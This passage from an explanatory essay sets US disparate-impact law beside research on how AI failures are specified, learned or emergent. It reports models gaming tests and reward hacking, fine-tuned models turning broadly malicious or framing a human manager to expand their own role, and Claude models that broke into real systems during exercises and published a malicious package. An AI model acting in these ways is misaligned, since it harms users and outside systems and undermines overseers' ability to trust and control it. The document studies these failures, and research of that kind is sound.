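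Legal scholars disagree about how courts would treat such choices. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect the law to regard most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. They also cite Pauline Kim, who argues that considering race to remove bias from a model doesn't classify anyone by race. *Ricci* can also be read narrowly. New Haven discarded the exam results after candidates had spent months preparing, and the Court said employers who are still designing a test may consider how to give every group a fair chance. A developer that compares models before anyone applies therefore seems to be in a stronger legal position than an employer that discards results.

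### From *Callais* to the June 2026 opinion

The Supreme Court has since adopted something like the view that an unequal outcome is only evidence of intent in voting law. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act protects minority voters from practices that weaken their votes. In 1980 four justices read it to cover only deliberate discrimination, and Congress responded in 1982 by adding a test based on results.

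Louisiana added a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts concluded that a map with only one probably violated Section 2. Non-Black voters challenged the new map. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026, that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The Court also changed the standard for Section 2, which now imposes liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred."

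Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, dissented and accused the majority of trying "to convert an effects test, as commanded by Congress, into a purpose test". The history supports her, since Congress changed the law in 1982 to get away from a purpose test. The majority's standard doesn't require proof of what legislators were thinking, but the effect still matters mainly as evidence of purpose.

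*Callais* didn't change Title VII. Six weeks later, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, extended the reasoning to employment. The head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had asked whether its guidance on disparate impact was constitutional. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, the lawyers answered that it was not. They concluded that disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and they set three limits:

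1. An employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diploma requirements are job related.
2. A plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, both in the initial complaint and later in the case.
3. A plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have a smaller impact and serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer keeps its practice.

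The last limit makes sense if a disparity is only evidence of intent, because an employer that refuses a more expensive test probably has an innocent reason. The presumption in the first limit is harder to defend. It favors the kinds of practices that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*, and it removes much of the burden of proof that Congress put on employers in 1991.

The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC officials published on July 1. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion. They also argue that *Callais* concerned deliberate race-based districting, which is very different from hiring, and that the office's standard would encourage employers to use unvalidated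 AI screening tools.

The Office of Legal Counsel treats an employer's refusal of an equally good alternative with a smaller racial gap as a sign of intentional discrimination. But it also holds that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer could therefore be accused of discriminating whether it refuses the alternative or adopts it because of the smaller gap. *Ricci* might protect an employer with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, though the Court has never decided whether that is enough under the Constitution.

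### What the federal government has withdrawn

The June opinion is part of a broader federal retreat. In April 2025, in Executive Order 14281, President Trump adopted a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Several agencies have acted since then:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. The Supreme Court had ended private disparate-impact suits under Title VI in 2001, so enforcement already depended on agencies.
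- On June 10, 2026, the Transportation Department removed disparate impact from its discrimination rules, as Chiem (2026), in *DOT Scrubs Disparate Impact From Discrimination Regs*, reported. Two days later the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability at all.
- In July the EEOC's withdrawal of its 1979 affirmative action guidelines took effect. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.
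- In August the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context. The FTC still plans to bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders.
- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have set out since 1978 how employers can show that a test is job related. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency expected to issue the final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal as under review at the White House. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early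 December.

Title VII itself has not changed. Job applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, states can still enforce their own laws, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts. Only Congress can repeal the 1991 Act, although the Supreme Court could reinterpret it or strike it down. The National Law Review notes that withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines could even hurt employers, because they would remain liable but lose an accepted method of proving their defense.

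### Intent without a disparity

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County*. The case raises the reverse question of whether people who say that a race-neutral policy deliberately targeted them must also show that it disproportionately harmed their group. The ruling could affect developers who try to narrow a gap in outcomes between groups.

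The case concerns four selective middle schools in a Maryland suburb of Washington, D.C. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district began considering poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students admitted fell. The district later switched to a lottery that students qualify for by test score. The required score is higher at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated. A group of parents argues that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls it a "colorblind lottery".

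The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The parents reply that under this test officials could set a racial target, meet it, and avoid any inquiry into their intent. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and 50% of those admitted. Officials think that is too many, so they rewrite the rules to bring its share down to 35%. The group is still overrepresented, but it has lost three in ten of its places because officials wanted fewer of its members admitted.

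If an unequal outcome is only evidence of intent, it is hard to see why plaintiffs should have to show one when emails or minutes might prove the same thing. A child whom a school rejects because of race also doesn't benefit from the success of other children in the same group. To win at trial, the parents would still have to show that the district wanted fewer Asian American students, since under *Feeney* it isn't enough that the district knew this would happen.

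The rule matters in the hiring example if the employer is a city, because the Constitution binds cities. Group A makes up half of the applicants and still gets 170 of the 320 interviews, or 53%, after the switch to the new model. So under the lower courts' approach, a rejected applicant from group A would have trouble challenging the switch on constitutional grounds. If the parents win, that applicant could sue with evidence that the city chose the model to reduce group A's share.

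### Harmful outputs as failures and as symptoms

Engineers face a similar choice when an AI system does something harmful. They can treat the harmful output as the failure, as Hubinger does when he defines impact alignment by whether an agent's actions are bad. Or they can treat it as evidence of what goal the system is pursuing, and so of what the system might do elsewhere. The first approach corresponds to the view that an unjustified barrier is wrong in itself, and the second to the view that a disparity is evidence of intent. The choice affects which repairs they would accept.

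Suppose the employer keeps its original screener and adds a step that moves people from group B up the list until the interview rates match. This removes the gap, though the ban on adjusting scores would probably make it illegal if the protected characteristic were race or sex. Someone who thinks the gap itself was the failure could stop there, but someone who thinks it was a symptom would object that the model still gives high scores to unbroken employment records. If the employer later used the same scores to decide whom to promote, the disparity could return, and the employer could not have seen this from the equal interview rates.

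Retraining the model to predict length of stay changes its objective and reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 4. If the wrong objective was the whole problem, retraining fixes it. But if the outcome matters in itself, the employer still has to justify the remaining 4 points or look for a model that performs as well with a smaller gap.

The auction example is awkward for the view that unequal outcomes matter only as evidence of a bad goal, because there is no bad goal to correct. Helping group B would require changing how the employer advertises, perhaps by also posting the job where other advertisers can't outbid it.

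Courts ask about purpose largely to decide whether someone did wrong, while engineers ask about a model's goal to predict its behavior. Engineers therefore have reason to act on good evidence of a bad goal even if it has not yet harmed anyone, whatever the Supreme Court decides about Montgomery County. This is no reason to ignore harm from a system whose goal is sound. When both the output and the goal may be at fault, engineers should save the original outputs before correcting them, because the uncorrected gap may be the best clue to what the model learned.

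## How does AI misbehavior come to be specified, learned or emergent?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misspecification, a flaw in the objective that people wrote, and goal misgeneralization, a learned failure that can occur even when the objective is fine. Neither label fits a model that becomes broadly malicious after being trained on one narrow task, or a skewed result that arises only because several systems compete.

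### A reward for the wrong thing

In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal objective while defeating its purpose. OpenAI described a case involving CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they used the score as the reward. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting targets repeatedly instead of finishing.

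The learning worked, since the agent found behavior that scored well. The failure counts as specified because someone who studied the scoring rule before training could in principle have worked out that driving in circles would score well, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do it.

Rewards from human judges can go wrong in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

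An unexpected solution can be a good one. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) places that move on the same spectrum as an agent flipping over a Lego block that its designers wanted it to stack. DeepMind concedes that it has no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, since the difference is whether the designers are pleased with the result.

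### Running right instead of getting the coin

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

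The researchers changed the game so that the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and it became good at reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally went past the coin.

Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same behavior in every training level, so the reward could not favor either goal. Running right was apparently easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better at test time, and more randomization helped further.

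The original agent did not entirely ignore the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than the researchers estimated it would if it couldn't see the coin and only bumped into it by accident.

It's also hard to say whether the agent's wrong goal was to move right or to reach the wall. The agent has two parts, an "actor" that picks moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, away from the place its critic rated highest. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, so "the agent's goal" is a simplification even in a system this small.

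Another experiment shows that the proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes through a new environment. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward R. The other treats it as a "device" that reacts mechanically to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the path on the first explanation is a weighted sum over all the rewards the agent might be pursuing:

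p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R)

The device explanation likewise sums over possible devices. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device. The researchers tried this on a small grid with artificially generated paths. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger systems and that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose.

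A simpler way to separate this failure from specification gaming is to score the bad behavior with the original reward. The circling boat gets a high score, while the agent that runs past the coin gets nothing.

### The same failure without a game

Langosco and colleagues' definition applies only to reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader one. A model is capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task well, and its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. A model misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new setting, it is capable of what its designers intended but its behavior is consistent only with some other goal. Under this definition, the model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

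One of the examples from Shah and colleagues arose unintentionally. Researchers had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the correct order, often alongside an expert bot that did so. The agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept losing points and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included its rewards.

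In a second example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but every sample dialogue also fit the rule "ask something before answering".

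In a third case, the agent itself caused the change in its situation. It earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

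Shah and colleagues also relate goal misgeneralization to specification gaming. They distinguish the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they train on, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming occurs when the design objective departs from the ideal one. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal, and the revealed objective departs from the design objective.

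None of this shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to display it.

### When training tolerates the wrong goal

In CoinRun the two goals never came apart during training. But training can miss a wrong goal even when some levels do expose it.

Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in 1,000 of the 100,000 training levels, or 1%, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting the coin and 0 for missing it. If an agent that always runs right misses the coin in those 1,000 levels and collects it in the other 99,000, its average reward is 0.99. An agent that seeks the coin and always gets it averages 1.00. The wrong goal lowers the average reward by only 0.01, even though the agent loses the whole reward in each of the 1,000 unusual levels. Training is never perfect, and a process that stops anywhere within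 0.02 of the best possible average could produce the agent that always runs right.

The wrong goal can even come out ahead. Compare the agent that runs right with one that seeks the coin wherever it is but fumbles 2% of the time in every level:

| Agent | Average reward in training | Largest expected loss in any level | Average reward if 90% of new levels separate the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs right | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
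| Seeks the coin, fumbles 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Anyone choosing by average training reward would pick the agent that runs right. Someone choosing by the largest loss would pick the coin-seeker.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about this. The first is that if the share of levels separating the two goals is no larger than the tolerance of training, then training on average reward across levels can accept an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal. It doesn't predict that training will produce such an agent. The second theorem concerns regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the reward the best possible agent would get there. If an agent's worst-case regret is within the tolerance of the minimum, its reward will be within the same tolerance of the best possible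 in any mix of levels from the same set.

Their experiments suggest that it often does. They built three maze games in which they could control the share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one. In two of the games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

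They also tested methods that search for levels where the agent's regret is high and train on those more often. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods led to the right goal when 1% of the levels were separating levels, a proportion at which standard training had failed. But in a game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than standard training. That method had to estimate the best possible reward from the best result seen so far, and good results in the unusual levels were too rare to make the estimate useful.

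The approach also depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. Developers must be able to train in the unusual situations once these are found, and the reward must be correct there. The second assumption is strong because a written reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Training in those situations to fix the learned failure could then bring back the specified one.

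When two goals call for the same best behavior throughout training but different behavior elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. Searching for situations with high regret can't help if no situation available in training separates the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof for that case.

### Which goal wins?

These proofs show only what may happen because they don't account for the learning system's tendencies. Whether the agent learns to chase coins or run to the right depends on which features it picks up easily and what it has learned before.

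In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to map those tendencies. They trained small neural-network agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

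The agents' choices were fairly orderly, even though their training had not taught them how to choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and the order of the stages made a difference. For instance, an agent that learned to seek a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value redness more and rings less than if its first goal had shared nothing with its second.

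Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including kinds of history not used to build the model. The experiments used toy mazes, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model. Still, the result suggests that a behavior can be foreseeable even when it is learned.

Earlier training can also make later training backfire. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. At first, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to the A questions only. Accuracy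 on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on the B questions fell from 0.40 to zero.

The model could still answer B questions, but training had selected Alice, who refuses them. Barzdukas and colleagues built this model deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Still, it shows that rewarding good behavior in one setting can destroy it in another without any loss of ability.

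### Correct according to whom?

Some alignment researchers dislike the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests there is a natural, correct way to extend what a system learned in training, and the system missed it. They think the word really means that the system did something its programmers didn't like.

Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports their point. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The training levels fit "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, so whether this was a mistake depends on which goal the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

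Defenders of the term reply that programmers talk this way all the time. When software does something its author didn't want, she says it did the wrong thing, and everyone understands that she means wrong according to her plan. This seems a fair defense of the term, but it concedes the objection, because if the designer never considered red lines and yellow gems, there may be no fact about which choice was correct.

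The objection is weaker for CoinRun, where the written reward gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so anyone can check that running past it is a failure. But the agent never received a reward in a level with a misplaced coin, so training gave it no information about what the rule required in those levels.

In both games, the label depends on the designer's intention, and the definition requires no intention in the model. This is nearly the reverse of disparate treatment, where the court looks for a motive in whoever made the decision.

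### Broad misconduct after narrow training

In all of these cases, a system competently does some other specific thing. The first kind of emergent failure is more diffuse. Researchers discovered it through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time on new requests. But when the researchers asked it harmless questions on other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice.

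Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Another model judged 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of questions to be misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Most tellingly, the effect seemed to disappear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the cause is the "perceived intent" of the assistant in the examples. Code that secretly endangers a user looks like the work of someone malicious, and the model may be learning to imitate that kind of character. "Intent" here is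 a property of the training examples as the model interprets them.

Other researchers have found internal features that fit this account. Training on insecure code strengthens one of these features, which they call a "toxic persona", and it then becomes active on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues think the phenomenon differs from goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent runs right in every level, but no single goal seems to connect the praise of Nazis and the bad medical advice that models produce after training on insecure code.

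Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later retested the models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational. GPT-4.1 gave a significant share of misaligned answers after all when the questions included cues from the training examples. An innocent explanation in the training data may therefore make misalignment appear only in certain contexts, rather than remove it entirely.

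Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed bad examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The effect was larger when they mixed 20% insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them like code. Training on 10,000 examples of good behavior after the bad training didn't remove the problem for prompts that looked like code.

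This makes the failure harder to notice, because a developer who asks the usual questions may conclude that the model is fine. It also makes the failure easier to trace, because the triggers, fish and code, point back to the data that caused it. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, but it isn't random. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

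### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. A developer could also get bad examples by accident, because models produce their own during reinforcement learning. For example, a model trained on coding problems may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is specification gaming, which people who work on language models usually call reward hacking.

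MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in this way also became misaligned outside coding (described in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). They cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight. One simple remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to describe the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. Models trained with this prompt still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned.

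Two groups have since tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute got models to cheat reliably, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Among models that had learned of the cheats from their prompts, the most misaligned averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across several tests.

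The results behind that average vary widely. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by fabricating a compliance violation by a human manager. One 32-billion-parameter model did this 27% of the time, although it gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of Betley's questions. Another model, which had learned about the cheats from documents, framed the manager in 65% of attempts. The largest model Golechha and colleagues tested showed hardly any increase in misconduct when it learned of the cheats from its prompt.

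Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect. They gave Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, 103 coding problems with tests they had altered to be wrong. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost all the time, and their misalignment rose as they cheated more, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

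Jose and Stastny also tried a seemingly stronger remedy. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. It then learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without this training. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

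Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misconduct, strengthened it. Whatever the explanation, a developer who relied on the model's statements about cheating would have badly misjudged the effect of the next round of training.

Here a specified failure led to an emergent one. The faulty tests rewarded cheating, and anyone could have found the fault by reading them. The tests contained nothing about colleagues, compliance or oversight.

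### A gap that came from prices

The second kind of emergent failure can occur even when no model has learned anything bad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an online ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its delivery was explicitly meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it.

The reason was that ads cost more to show to young women. Many advertisers want to reach them, particularly those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada. An algorithm that tries to get the most views for the money will therefore show the ad to more men.

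Suppose an advertiser has $1,000, and 1,000 views by men cost $5 while 1,000 views by women cost $8 (these prices are invented). Splitting the money equally would buy 100,000 views by men and 62,500 by women. Buying the cheapest views first would buy 200,000 views by men, if that many were available, and none by women. The advertiser didn't ask for either result.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that this mechanism is possible in theory. Lambrecht and Tucker add evidence that it operates in a real market, and they report the same pattern on other major digital platforms. In their Google experiment, Datta and colleagues could not tell whether an advertiser had aimed its ads at men. Lambrecht and Tucker ran the campaign themselves, so they knew what the advertiser had asked for. The gap is still no evidence of anyone's attitude to women in science, because the other advertisers were competing to reach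 women, which is roughly the opposite of excluding them.

### Where the categories blur

People choose both the objective and the data, so the boundary between specified and learned failures is partly a matter of definition. DeepMind counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that standard, the CoinRun team specified the task badly, because they put the coin in the same place in every level. Langosco and colleagues count only the reward, and by their standard the specification was perfect. The two groups agree about what happened and differ only in what they count as specification.

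As in the hiring example, a learned failure can be deliberate. Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin's position to see whether the agent would fail.

Sometimes the category depends on facts that outsiders don't have. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed tips on how to shoplift, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. If the people who rated its answers had mostly seen innocent questions, the model may have learned "be informative" where the developers meant "be informative unless it does harm". That would be goal misgeneralization. But the developers had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. If the raters therefore preferred the shoplifting tips, the model learned what the feedback rewarded, and the failure was specified. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings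 of such answers had been inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues left the question open.

The ad study is ambiguous too. Someone wrote the rule that the system should deliver ads cost-effectively, and the system followed it. But the failure is emergent in that the rule produces a gap only in combination with other advertisers' bids, which the rule's author didn't control. If the platform had known about the pattern in those bids for years, it would be harder to say that no one was responsible for the gap.

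The categories seem most useful for deciding what to fix. OpenAI could have fixed the boat's behavior by changing how it was scored. Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the CoinRun agent by moving some coins, without changing the reward. A different message or a better-trained model would not have changed what other advertisers were willing to pay in the case of the career ad.

Some failures need more than one repair. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In the worst case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

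Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it also blamed the models for being reckless and for explaining away evidence that the internet they had reached was real. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, but also that a model should behave well even when such precautions fail. Its researchers searched the training data for the source of this biased reasoning. They found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the reasoning didn't become more common during training, and they could not identify a single root cause.

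## Do the legal and the technical distinctions line up?

Designed harm doesn't always match intentional discrimination in real cases, nor learned harm disparate impact, although they seem to match in the hiring example. The programmer who set a higher passing score for group B discriminated openly, while the employer that trained a model on past hires may not have noticed what the model learned. Lawyers disagree about the hardest kind of case, in which a model learns to use race although nobody wanted it to.

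### Sorting cases by origin and intention

US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom one widely used algorithm gave the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Because Black patients have worse access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients, so even an accurate cost forecast understates their needs. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and removing the bias would raise their share to 46.5%.

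This failure is specified because developers chose to predict cost, and anyone who knew about that choice and about unequal access to care could have foreseen the result. But nobody needs to have wanted Black patients to get less help, since cost is easy to measure and health systems have ordinary reasons to care about it. Under *Feeney*, even developers who foresaw the disparity would not have intended it unless they chose cost partly because of its effect on Black patients. Where the law allows a disparate-impact claim, the patients would not have to prove that developers foresaw or intended the disparity, and they could propose predicting illness as an obvious less discriminatory alternative.

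A food delivery company's algorithm for ranking its riders is harder to classify. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of the litigation, explains that the company did not deduct points when a rider had an accident at work or the platform malfunctioned, but made no such allowance for some other causes of absence. The court concluded that this was a deliberate design choice and not a technical limitation. That rules out an oversight, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to hurt riders who were absent for those other reasons, since it may only have wanted reliable deliveries.

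Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known learned failure in hiring. The company began building it in 2014 and realized by 2015 that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It edited the tool to treat terms related to women as neutral, but had given up by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot* repeats Amazon's statement that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

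Nobody seems to have wanted the tool to score women lower. But suppose Amazon had discovered the problem in 2015 and used the tool anyway because a manager preferred to hire men. That would have been intentional discrimination, even though the model's parameters were exactly the same. The bias would still have come from the training data, and the intent to discriminate would have come later.

Discrimination through a trained model can also be intentional from the start. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call it "masking" when a prejudiced employer uses data mining to hide deliberate discrimination. The employer could pick biased training examples on purpose, or define a "good employee" in a way that favors one group, and then present the model as impartial. Barocas and Selbst doubted that this would be common, because employment discrimination is already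 hard to prove and a prejudiced employer therefore has little reason to pay for an elaborate way to hide it. That argument is weaker now that building a model is less expensive than it was in 2016.

Redlining, the practice of denying services to neighborhoods considered "risky" because of the race of the people who lived there, was a low-tech precursor of masking. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, note that Americans originally used the term "proxy discrimination" for intentional practices of this kind. Facebook later made a similar practice easy online by letting advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", which led to class actions and charges from the federal housing department (Xiang and Raji, 2019, *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*).

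| Origin of the harm | Someone wanted the group to lose out | Nobody needs to have wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Redlining; an advertiser that excludes an ethnic group in order to keep it out | The health algorithm that predicted cost |
| Learned | Masking, with training data chosen to keep a group out | Amazon's résumé tool |
| Emergent | An advertiser that counts on its rivals' bids to keep women from seeing its job ad (invented) | The science-career ad that cost more to show to women |

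Designed harm can be unintentional, as with the health algorithm, and learned harm can be intentional, as with masking. The delivery company is hard to place because the grid's two columns don't cover people who knew and didn't care. Masking and the invented advertiser are possibilities, not documented events. Such conduct may be rare, or it may only be hard to catch, since successful masking would look from the outside just like Amazon's accident.

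### What makes a feature a proxy

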